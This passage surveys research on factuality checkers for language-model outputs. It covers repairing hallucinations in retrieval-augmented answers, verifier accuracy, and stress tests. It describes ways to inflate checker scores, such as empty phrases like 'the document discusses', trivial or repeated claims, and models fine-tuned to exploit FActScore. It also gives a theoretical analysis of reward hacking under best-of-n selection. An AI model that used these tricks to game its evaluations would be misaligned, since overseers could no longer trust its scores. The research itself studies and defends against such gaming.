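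A program that finds an unsupported claim can delete it or repair it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared deletion with two ways of repairing the claim. They used RAGTruth, a benchmark of summaries, answers and descriptions that language models wrote from supplied sources. Human annotators had marked the unsupported passages.

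A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test responses. The annotators had found errors in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector also missed 203 responses with annotated errors, which the program therefore never repaired. A rule-based splitter divided the 916 responses into 7,926 claims, and a verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supports each one. It gave 3,014 claims a probability below 0.5. The researchers handled these claims in three ways:

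- Deletion removes all of them.
- Substitution replaces a claim with the source passage that overlaps with it most, and deletes the claim if the passage fails a check.
- Rewriting asks a smaller language model to correct the claim. If the new version fails the check, the program tries substitution and then deletion.

The check rejects names, dates and numbers that are not in the source, and runs the verifier again on the edited text.

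One response contained the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison sentence but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both facts because the splitter had left them in one claim. A finer split might have saved the true one. Substitution produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison".

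Three language models then judged whether each response still contained any unsupported content. The table shows the share of responses in which they found any, and how much of the original remained.

| | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| According to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
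| According to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |

The ranking of the methods is better established than the size of their effects. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, with deletion first and rewriting last, but their estimates varied widely. Deletion lowered the share by 39.2 points according to Qwen, 26.1 according to Llama and 4.3 according to Gemma. Qwen-2.5-32B was also the verifier that chose which claims to delete, so some of its larger figure may reflect its own errors. Gemma's figure is hard to interpret because Gemma flagged nearly everything, including 97.7% of the original responses in which people had found no errors. Qwen and Llama flagged 74.4% and 78.4% of those responses.

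The amount of text kept is a poor measure of quality. In a restaurant description, substitution replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". This counts as retained text, although the original meaning is gone. Nobody rated the repaired responses for usefulness, completeness or fluency.

#### The verifier against human labels

Mulakkayala and colleagues matched 6,921 of the claims to the annotators' marks. The verifier rejected 2,584 of these, but only 1,035 of the rejected claims overlapped with a passage that people had marked as unsupported. Its precision was therefore 0.401, meaning that about three in five rejections went against the human labels. Its recall was 0.858, so it caught most of the marked errors.

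As a result, the program edited 83.5% of the responses that people had labelled clean. It deleted an average of 2.7 claims from each edited response. Having the verifier reject only claims with a probability below 0.1 would have helped only a little, raising precision to 0.464 and lowering recall to 0.789.

### Errors missing from the human labels

These figures assume that the annotators found all the errors, but there is good evidence that they missed many. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group re-annotated 408 RAGTruth responses and raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for almost the whole test set. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 1,546 responses where a language model's judgement differed from the original labels, and they found errors in 676 responses that had none marked before. The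 total number of responses with errors rose by a factor of about 1.7.

Many of the errors the annotators missed are small. One source reported an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, which the response turned into "100 passengers and 5 crew". The largest group of new errors are generalisations that go beyond the source. Some of these count as errors only if the reader interprets the text strictly.

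The revised labels may also be biased towards finding errors, because the reviewers knew that a language model had flagged every response they looked at. The researchers checked 70 of the unflagged responses and found the original labels more than 98% accurate, so the revision probably missed few errors of the kinds they were looking for.

Errors missing from the labels would make Mulakkayala's verifier look worse than it is. If half of its 1,549 apparent false alarms were real errors, its precision would be 0.70 instead of 0.40. Its recall could rise or fall, because the verifier may have missed other unlabelled errors.

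The 676 responses are about 38% of those originally labelled clean in the test set. At that rate, about 67 of the 176 responses labelled clean in the repair study would contain errors. The true number is probably higher, since a detector had already flagged all 176 as suspicious. But the program edited 147 of them, so missing labels may not explain all the edits.

VeriScore, which checks claims against retrieved evidence, is also more reliable when it accepts a claim than when it rejects one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared its verdicts with human judgements. On claims where two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A filter that deletes every rejected claim would therefore lose many good ones.

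### Why deletion raises precision

With S supported claims and N unsupported ones, claim precision is S / (S + N). Deleting an unsupported claim lowers N without changing S, so deleting them all raises precision to 100% if at least one supported claim remains. This score is guaranteed when the same checker is used to choose which claims to delete and to measure the result.

An independent measure can also improve while the filter makes many mistakes. By the original human labels, 82.6% of the matched claims in the repair study were supported, compared with 96.1% of those the verifier accepted. Deleting the rejected claims thus raised precision by 13 points, even though most of them were supported according to the same labels. Deletion also removed 27% of all the supported claims, a loss that precision does not measure.

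Empty outputs cause a further problem, because their precision is zero divided by zero. Conformal factuality counts them as correct. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives responses without claims a precision of zero. Leaving such responses out raised the precision of one method, FAITH, from 0.101 to 0.781 on a set of general instructions. To interpret a precision score, a reader needs to know how empty outputs were scored and how many there were.

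#### Measuring what remains

Several measures can reveal excessive deletion:

| Measure | What it records | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty rate | Share of outputs with at least one claim left | One trivial claim is enough |
| Power | Share of the correct claims that the filter kept | Treats all claims as equally important |
| Recall@K | Supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1 | K is a guess at how many claims an answer needs |
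| Recall of reference facts | Share of the facts in a reference list that the output covers | Depends on the list |
| Sufficient correctness | Whether the output has enough correct information to answer the question | Needs a person or a model to judge |

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that K is a practical substitute, because nobody can list every claim that an ideal long answer should contain. Researchers often combine recall@K with precision as F1@K. Suppose an answer has three supported claims and one unsupported claim, and K is 4. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. Deleting the unsupported claim raises precision to 1 and F1 to 0.86. Also deleting two supported claims leaves precision at 1 but cuts F1 to 0.40.

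*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) criticises the common practice of using one K for a whole dataset, since prompts need different amounts of detail. It instead reports the number of supported claims, along with a separate helpfulness rating because filler claims increase the count as much as useful ones do. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compares the output with a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents, which can show that an important fact is missing.

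Chen and colleagues' measure of sufficient correctness comes closest to showing whether a reader still gets an answer. They also calculate it only for outputs that contained enough information before filtering, which separates the damage done by the filter from flaws in the original answer.

In *Integrative Decoding*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 for detailed descriptions of 120 subjects and had GPT-4 judge each claim. One earlier method, which compares sampled answers and writes a new one from them, raised precision from 90.0% to 92.5% but lowered recall@128 from 70.7% to 47.3%, or from about 90 true claims per answer to about 61.

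The paper's own method gives the model one earlier sample at a time as a reference and combines the resulting predictions for each new token. It reached a precision of 92.2% and a recall of 77.7%, so higher precision does not have to mean less detail.

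## Tests of what the checkers respond to

Human labels show how often a checker is right, but not what it responds to. To find out, researchers edit a text in a known way and compare the scores before and after. The score should rise when the edit corrects an error and stay about the same when the edit only changes the wording.

### How far surface features go

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six checkers on machine-written summaries. They revised the study in November 2025. The checkers were:

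- QuestEval, which compares answers drawn from the summary and the source
- SummaC-Conv, which uses an entailment model to compare pairs of sentences
- UniEval, a language model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary
- AlignScore, a model trained on several tasks that involve comparing two texts
- MiniCheck, here in a smaller version than the one that Harary and colleagues used as a judge
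- GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, with a prompt that asks for a consistency score

The researchers first tested how well a program could judge faithfulness without comparing meanings. They trained a small neural network on features such as the share of word pairs and names that a summary has in common with its source, the share of new words, and how much the summary shortens the source. The training and test summaries came from different datasets, all with human labels. The network did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on summaries of documents, and beat all three on summaries of dialogues. AlignScore, MiniCheck and the prompted model did better than the network.

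The revised study uses such a network to sort summaries into easy cases, which can be judged from surface features alone, and hard cases, which cannot. The checkers did worse on the hard cases. This drop alone does not prove that the checkers rely on surface features, because subtle errors are difficult for any method. It does mean that an average over a whole benchmark overstates how well a checker handles subtle errors, which are probably the ones that matter most when all the candidates are fluent and close to the source.

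### Corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace tested the checkers more directly with summaries known to contain errors, each paired with a version that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model reword the faulty summaries without fixing the errors.

Correcting errors raised the scores from AlignScore, MiniCheck and the prompted model the most. UniEval's score rose less, and the scores from SummaC-Conv and QuestEval hardly changed. Adding an unrelated but true sentence from the source, without fixing the error, often raised the score at least as much as fixing it. The effect was largest for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. For MiniCheck and the prompted model, it was smaller than that of a correction.

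Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, made similar edits to summaries of long documents. The table shows average scores for 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. People wrote the original summaries, and GPT-4o edited them.

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negations added |
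|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing lowered the first three checkers' scores considerably, while UniEval and MiniCheck were much more stable. A reranker that used one of the first three would tend to prefer candidates that copy the source's wording.

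The last column is less damaging to the checkers than it looks, because many of the negated rewrites changed the meaning. One changed a statement that ensuring reliable performance remained unsolved into a statement that ensuring unreliable performance "remains solved". An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradicting the originals, compared with at most 5.2% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to checking sentences one at a time, but many of those scores may be correct. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that negations lowered scores, but the same doubt applies because they used a similar prompt and only spot-checked the results.

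A checker's score also depends on how much source text it receives. For each summary sentence, Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the most similar source sentences. AlignScore's average for the same legal summaries was 0.36 when it received only these sentences and 0.64 when it also received two neighbouring sentences on each side.

### Empty sentences that raise the score

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to inflate the scores. They took the fifth of summaries that each checker scored highest and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. This gave them the fragment "the document discusses", which makes no claim. They also wrote a sentence that only states that the summary agrees with the document.

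The table shows examples that the researchers picked for their large effects. The first three use the assertion and the last uses the fragment.

| Checker | Original summary | Added text alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Over the whole test set, these four checkers scored the empty phrases more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Appending a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a human correction did. For most of the trained checkers, this gain was at least as large as the gain from replacing a small model's summaries with those of a large model such as GPT-4.

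Averaging accounts for much of this, because well-supported sentences dilute an error. In the library example, adding "It closes on Mondays", scored 0.97, to candidate A changes the average as follows:

before: (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.625
after: (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.74

The text still contains the unsupported sentence about the fire, with the same low score. In general, adding a sentence with score s to a text of k sentences with average m changes the average by (s − m) / (k + 1). Texts with the lowest averages therefore gain the most, and a text with a very high average can end up with a lower one. MiniCheck's score for the legal summaries fell from 0.84 to 0.78 when GPT-4o added a source sentence, which suggests that MiniCheck scored the added sentences below the rest.

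In the table of examples, the combined scores from UniEval and MiniCheck are almost exactly the averages of the two separate scores. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the averages would be about 0.63, but the combined scores are 0.85 and 0.76, so averaging does not fully explain the results. In reranking, such sentences do the most harm when only some of the candidates contain them.

### Prompted checkers and their own knowledge

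The prompted GPT-4o-mini's scores were the hardest to inflate of the six checkers', but it also draws on what it learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace compared its scores for supported and unsupported summaries, using both true sources and sources that contradict known facts. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases with true sources and 3.1% with counterfactual ones.

A failure rate of 3.1% is too low to support the researchers' conclusion that GPT models often fall back on their own knowledge, even though it is about 15 times the rate with true sources. However, the test counts only cases where the two summaries swapped order. A smaller shift could still push a claim below a fixed threshold and cause a filter to delete it.

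In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in a related task. Their 13 judge models graded whether an answer matched a reference answer, then graded again after the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong one. For example, if the reference names Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, a judge should accept the answer "Bing Russell". GPT-4o rejected it because the right answer is Shere Khan.

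Some replacements, like this one, were random names or terms of the same type, and others were plausible mistakes. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy on any of four question sets.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 points | 13.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 points | 16.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 points | 19.1 points |
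| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |

Lee and colleagues write that all the judges lost substantial accuracy, but GPT-5 did not. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B was much more reliable than the ordinary one. Changing the instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. On science questions with random replacements, telling it to rely only on the reference reduced its accuracy loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2.

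*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge when its grades differed from people's. It warns that newer models could be worse, but bases this on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks. The results for GPT-5 as a judge suggest the opposite. Grading short answers is also simpler than checking a summary against a long article, so neither study settles how current models behave as faithfulness checkers.

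The problem matters in practice when the source is newer than the checker. Suppose an article reports that a town has elected a new mayor, and one of the generated summaries names the previous mayor. A checker trained before the election may score the outdated summary too high and the faithful one too low. The generator may have the same outdated knowledge, which makes such a summary more likely.

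Lee and colleagues found the smallest losses on questions about fast-changing facts and larger losses on those about stable facts. Sources may therefore be riskiest when they report a change in something that had been true for many years.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Trivial claims can inflate a faithfulness score even when the checker splits the text into atomic claims. FActScore, a widely used checker, splits a biography into claims, compares each with Wikipedia and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. A claim such as "she is a person" counts as much as the name of a book she wrote.

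Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two models to exploit the checker by writing biographies that made only trivial claims or repeated the same easy facts. They wrote a few samples, had Mistral 7B generate more in the same style, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2 on the results. Their method, also called CORE, removes such claims before the checker verifies the rest.

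| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, by Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial claims, by Mistral 7B | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated claims, by Mistral 7B | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| Trivial claims, by GPT-2 | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| Repeated claims, by GPT-2 | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored higher than ordinary biographies from a far more capable model just by writing trivial claims. It scored badly when it repeated claims instead, perhaps because a model has to know at least one fact to repeat.

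Core starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person exists". An entailment model estimates how probable each claim c is given each statement h on the list, and the claim's weight is:

w(c) = min −log P(c | h), with the minimum taken over all statements h

A claim that is 99% probable given one of these statements has a weight of about 0.01, while a claim that is at most 5% probable given any of them has a weight of at least 3. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. This removes paraphrases of the same fact. Core also requires a minimum share of the claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because splitting sentences into claims can introduce errors.

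In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made each supported claim false with a probability of one half, and then appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough filler, the damaged biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened with Core.

Core's weights measure how informative a claim is, not how relevant it is. The filler claim "The library closes on Mondays" would keep a high weight, because most libraries don't have to close on Mondays. Core can also use a separate relevance judgement, which depends on a language model.

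### True events in a false order

A text can also mislead when every claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing before the violence, the outing appears to have caused the violence.

The MontageLie benchmark contains stories that rearrange events from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story in which the events happened in the shuffled order. In the easiest version, 80% to 90% of pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15% were. People checked 200 of the stories and found that nearly all contained the same events as the original but had a different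 meaning.

The table shows how well checkers separated the correct summaries from the rearranged ones, averaged over the difficulty levels. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Checker | What it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 50.5 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | The whole text | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 64.2 |

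The same model did much better when it read the whole text than when it judged the claims separately. This is expected, because the average of separate scores does not depend on the order of the claims. But even 64.2 is a poor result, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 68.8 on the easiest stories to 58.6 on the hardest.

Zheng and colleagues' own checker, DoveScore, adds a test of the order of events:

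score = α · E · O + (1 − α) · D

E is the share of event claims that the source supports, O measures how well their order matches the source, D is the share of other claims that the source supports, and α is the share of all claims that are about events. DoveScore reached 65.3, far above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. The study did not include the stronger models released since.

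### Agreement among checkers

The choice of checker matters more if different checkers flag different errors. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on real outputs with human labels, from 14 datasets of summaries and answers. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, had nearly the same balanced accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

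GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck often flagged different claims. On five of the datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them called unsupported. This is partly because they apply different thresholds. On one set of answers to expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's two rates were nearly the reverse. Two checkers could rank claims in the same order and still disagree in this way, so the overlap in flagged claims understates their agreement for reranking. The overlap is more relevant to claim filters, which use a threshold.

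A checker's small errors on individual claims add up over a whole text. When checking summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of summaries with at least one such claim by up to 29.8 percentage points.

The checkers in that study date from 2023 and 2024. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared newer ones with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 28.6%. If Qwen's disagreements are independent from sentence to sentence, it would match the annotator on every sentence of a five-sentence summary 46% to 59% of the time.

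Some of the checkers' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, as the new annotations of RAGTruth showed. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) argues that people should review each case where a language model disagrees with a benchmark's label, because a fixed set of labels is a limited test of current models.

Checkers can also agree because they share a design. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four claim-based checkers, including FActScore and VeriScore, to compare human summaries with those of language models. All four scored the human summaries higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion, typically by treating any claim missing from the source as an error. The four checkers search for evidence outside the source, so they give credit for true background knowledge. Their agreement provides evidence about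 factual accuracy but little about faithfulness.

### Misleading text in ordinary outputs

Most of the tests above use text that researchers constructed to expose a weakness. They show that a checker can fail, but the failure affects reranking only if ordinary candidates contain similar text. The evidence on whether they do differs from one weakness to another.

Repetition seems to be uncommon in generated texts. When *DnDScore* (2024) used Core to remove duplicate claims, FActScore changed by less than 2% in most set-ups and by almost 4% in one. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, Core lowered the score of ordinary biographies by 4.4 points. It lowered the score of answers to medical questions, which they scored with a checker that uses web searches, by 12.1 points, from 83.4% to 71.3%. Trivial or repeated claims may therefore be a bigger problem in some subjects than in others.

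Unsupported claims often share wording with the source, which can mislead checkers. The checkers Godbole and Jia tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the source, in both summaries and long answers. They also rejected many supported claims that used different words. MiniCheck often changed its verdict from supported to unsupported when it processed a long document in pieces and the evidence for a claim was spread across more than one piece. These were ordinary outputs, so the same cases would arise in reranking.

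The phrase "the document discusses" came from real summaries with high scores. Ramprasad and Wallace did not measure how often the phrase changes which candidate is selected, but many summaries open with similar words. By contrast, nobody has shown how often ordinary summaries rearrange events as misleadingly as the MontageLie stories do.

The citation experiment described earlier gives the most direct evidence. Choosing among only four ordinary ChatGPT answers per question inflated the scores from the entailment model TRUE, so TRUE must overrate such answers fairly often.

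## What theory says about picking the highest score

Probability theory explains why the score of a selected output tends to be too high. It also predicts how the output's true quality changes as n, the number of candidates, grows. "True quality" can be any target, such as a label that is 1 for a faithful summary and 0 for an unfaithful one.

### Where the winner ranks

Suppose a model writes a huge number of outputs for one prompt and a checker scores each one. An output's quantile, u, is the share of outputs that score below it, so an output with u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of them. A randomly chosen output is equally likely to have any value of u between 0 and 1.

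Best-of-n draws n outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest quantile. That quantile is below u only if all n draws are below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n · uⁿ⁻¹. If Q(u) is the mean true quality of outputs at quantile u, the mean true quality after selection is:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this density to study selection by an imperfect score, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work. The formula assumes independent draws, so it does not apply exactly to the candidates left in a beam search. It also assumes that no two outputs have the same score.

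V(n) depends on the scores only through their ranking. As n grows, the density of the winner's quantile, u, concentrates near 1. Its average is n/(n + 1), which is 0.8 for n = 4 and 0.985 for n = 64. Between those two values of n, the chance that the winner comes from the top-scoring 1% of outputs rises from 4% to 47%. A checker's average accuracy over all outputs is weak evidence of its accuracy on that top 1%, so it is a poor guide to how well selection works with many candidates.

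An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner. Gui and colleagues express its value as follows:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ · (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here uⁿ is the probability that the first n draws all fall below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the next draw falls above it. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 for the hundredth sample (n = 99). The value of that sample therefore depends mainly on whether true quality is rising or falling around the 99th percentile of the scores.

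If Q rises all the way to the top, V always rises with more samples. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns for V as n grows: it rises steadily, rises then falls, falls then rises, or falls steadily. They state a theorem that no other pattern is possible as long as true quality is bounded, but this is too broad. Suppose Q is 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles and in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. Then V is 0.49 for one sample, 0.90 for 10, 0.10 for 1,000 and almost 1 for 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Gui and colleagues prove a narrower result, that V never has more turning points than Q, so if Q has a single peak, V has at most one.

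### When half the variation is error

Suppose that true quality and the checker's error are independent, that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is their sum. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest score among ten outputs averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of any given score, and the true quality of the highest-scoring output averages 1.09.

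| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Picking the highest-scoring output improves true quality here, and the gain keeps growing as n grows. But the score overstates that gain by a factor of two at every n. Because of the checker's errors, choosing among 100 candidates gives about the same true quality as choosing among 16 with a perfect checker.

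Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. This can happen even if no individual score is biased. In this example, the errors average zero over all outputs, but a high score is more likely to have a positive error.

If the errors have variance σ² instead of 1, the true share of the gain is 1/(1 + σ²). This share would differ between datasets, as it did in the citation experiment, where people confirmed a larger part of TRUE's gain on ELI5 than on ASQA. The scores in that experiment are not normally distributed, so the formula describes its results only roughly.

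Someone who knows the share can correct the reported gain by multiplying it by that share. The correction doesn't improve the selection, because multiplying every score by the same share leaves the ranking unchanged.

### A checker that only accepts or rejects

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, and the program returns an accepted answer at random. This checker is fairly good, and accepts far fewer false answers than the judge models that Jacovi and colleagues tested.

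If a share p of the model's answers is true, the share of accepted answers that are true is:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

On a question where 30% of the samples are true, the chance that an accepted sample is true is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. On a harder question where 2% are true, it is 0.018/0.116, or 16%. Increasing the number of samples, n, changes neither figure and only makes it more likely that the checker accepts at least one.

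On the hard question, the checker accepts at least one of 10 samples 71% of the time, and at least one of 50 samples 99.8% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the share of returned answers that pass the check approaches 100%, but the share that are true levels off at 16%. A set of 100 samples contains at least one true answer 87% of the time, but the checker cannot distinguish true answers from the false ones it accepts.

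Gui and colleagues give a general version of this calculation. The odds that an output is true, given its score, equal the odds before checking times a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often true outputs get that score than false ones do. Here the ratio for acceptance is 0.9/0.1, or 9. To reach 90% accuracy on the hard question, it would have to be 441, so a checker that accepts 90% of true answers could accept only about one in 500 false ones. For questions that a model rarely answers correctly, a better checker therefore helps much more than a larger n.

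A graded score can do better than a pass-or-fail one, but only if the likelihood ratio keeps rising towards the top of the scale.

### A rare defect that always wins

Suppose that 0.5% of a model's outputs contain a defect that always gets the top score. A defective output is then selected whenever a set of n outputs contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The sentences described above that merely assert agreement with the source are a real but less extreme example of such a defect.

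The damage depends on how good the other candidates are. The table combines the defect with the normal distributions from the earlier example and assumes that defective outputs have a true quality of 0, the same as an average sample.

| Candidates | A defective output wins | True quality without the defect | True quality with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.09 | 1.03 |
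| 40 | 18% | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 27% | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| 256 | 72% | 2.00 | 0.55 |

With four candidates, the defect lowers true quality by about 0.01, too little for most experiments to detect. True quality peaks at around 40 candidates. At 256 it is lower than at four, while the average score keeps rising.

Gui and colleagues prove a general limit on effects of this kind. If two checkers differ only in how true quality varies within the top share δ of their scores, their results after selection differ by at most:

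(highest quality − lowest quality) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

For small n, this is roughly nδ times the range of quality. A problem confined to the top 0.5% therefore has little effect until n approaches 200.

A successful test with a small n therefore cannot show that a larger n is safe. Given any results for up to K candidates, Gui and colleagues can construct a checker that produces nearly the same results up to K but loses the whole gain at larger n. Finding a defect also takes many samples if nobody knows what to look for. A developer would need to examine about 600 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one with this defect. Examining the highest-scoring outputs would reveal it much sooner.

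### How the distribution of errors matters

Gui and colleagues also study the case where no single defect exists but errors vary in size. In their main model, the score is true quality plus an error. They assume that true quality has upper and lower limits, that the errors are independent of true quality, and that the language model draws its samples independently.

A very high score could come from a good output with a moderate scoring error or from a bad output with a larger one. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the larger error is. Suppose half the outputs are true, with quality 1, and half are false, with quality 0. An output with score s then has an error of s − 1 if it is true and s if it is false. If p is the density of the errors, the odds that the output is true are p(s − 1)/p(s).

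This ratio depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal (Gaussian) errors, large errors become rare so quickly that the ratio grows without limit. With Laplace errors, the decline is exponential, so the ratio stays constant. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow Student's t-distribution, extreme values are common enough that the ratio falls back towards 1. The table shows the share of outputs that are true at three scores. The first three results columns use the standard form of each distribution, with a scale of 1 and, for Student's t, three degrees of freedom. In the last column, the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for true outputs and 2 for false ones.

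| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors | Larger errors on false outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% | 0% |

If the score's errors are Gaussian, the true quality of the selected output slowly approaches the best the model can produce as the number of candidates, n, grows. For many continuous distributions of quality, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), so going from 100 to 10,000 candidates removes only about 29% of the gap that remains at 100.

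With Laplace errors, true quality rises and then levels off, at 73% in this example. After that, extra samples use more compute but bring almost no benefit.

With heavy-tailed errors, the true quality of the selected answer eventually returns to the average of an unselected sample as n grows. Any earlier gain disappears, so some finite n gives the best result. For a model whose answers are true half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. More degrees of freedom mean lighter tails, so the decline starts at a larger n.

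The decline in quality can begin only after more candidates than a test includes. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom caused a decline at every level of correlation between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom did not, although the theory predicts that they would with enough candidates. Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors among Gaussian ones eventually brings quality back to the average.

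The last column covers errors that depend on quality. When errors are Gaussian but their standard deviation varies with quality, the selected output's quality approaches the level where errors are largest. If bad outputs have the largest errors, the result can be worse than picking an output at random. In one simulation with a quality scale from −1.73 to 1.73, the selected output's true quality fell 1.94 from its peak and ended below random choice. A checker can fail this way and still rank most outputs well. In one setting that failed, its ranking accuracy was 0.828.

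#### Earlier results and the independence assumption

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches similar conclusions with a different model, in which a program accepts any output whose score exceeds a threshold and true quality has no upper limit. If the errors are independent of quality and have tails lighter than any exponential, the average true quality of accepted outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and their tails are sufficiently heavier than those of true quality, that average falls back to the average for all outputs. Neither theorem covers Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential.

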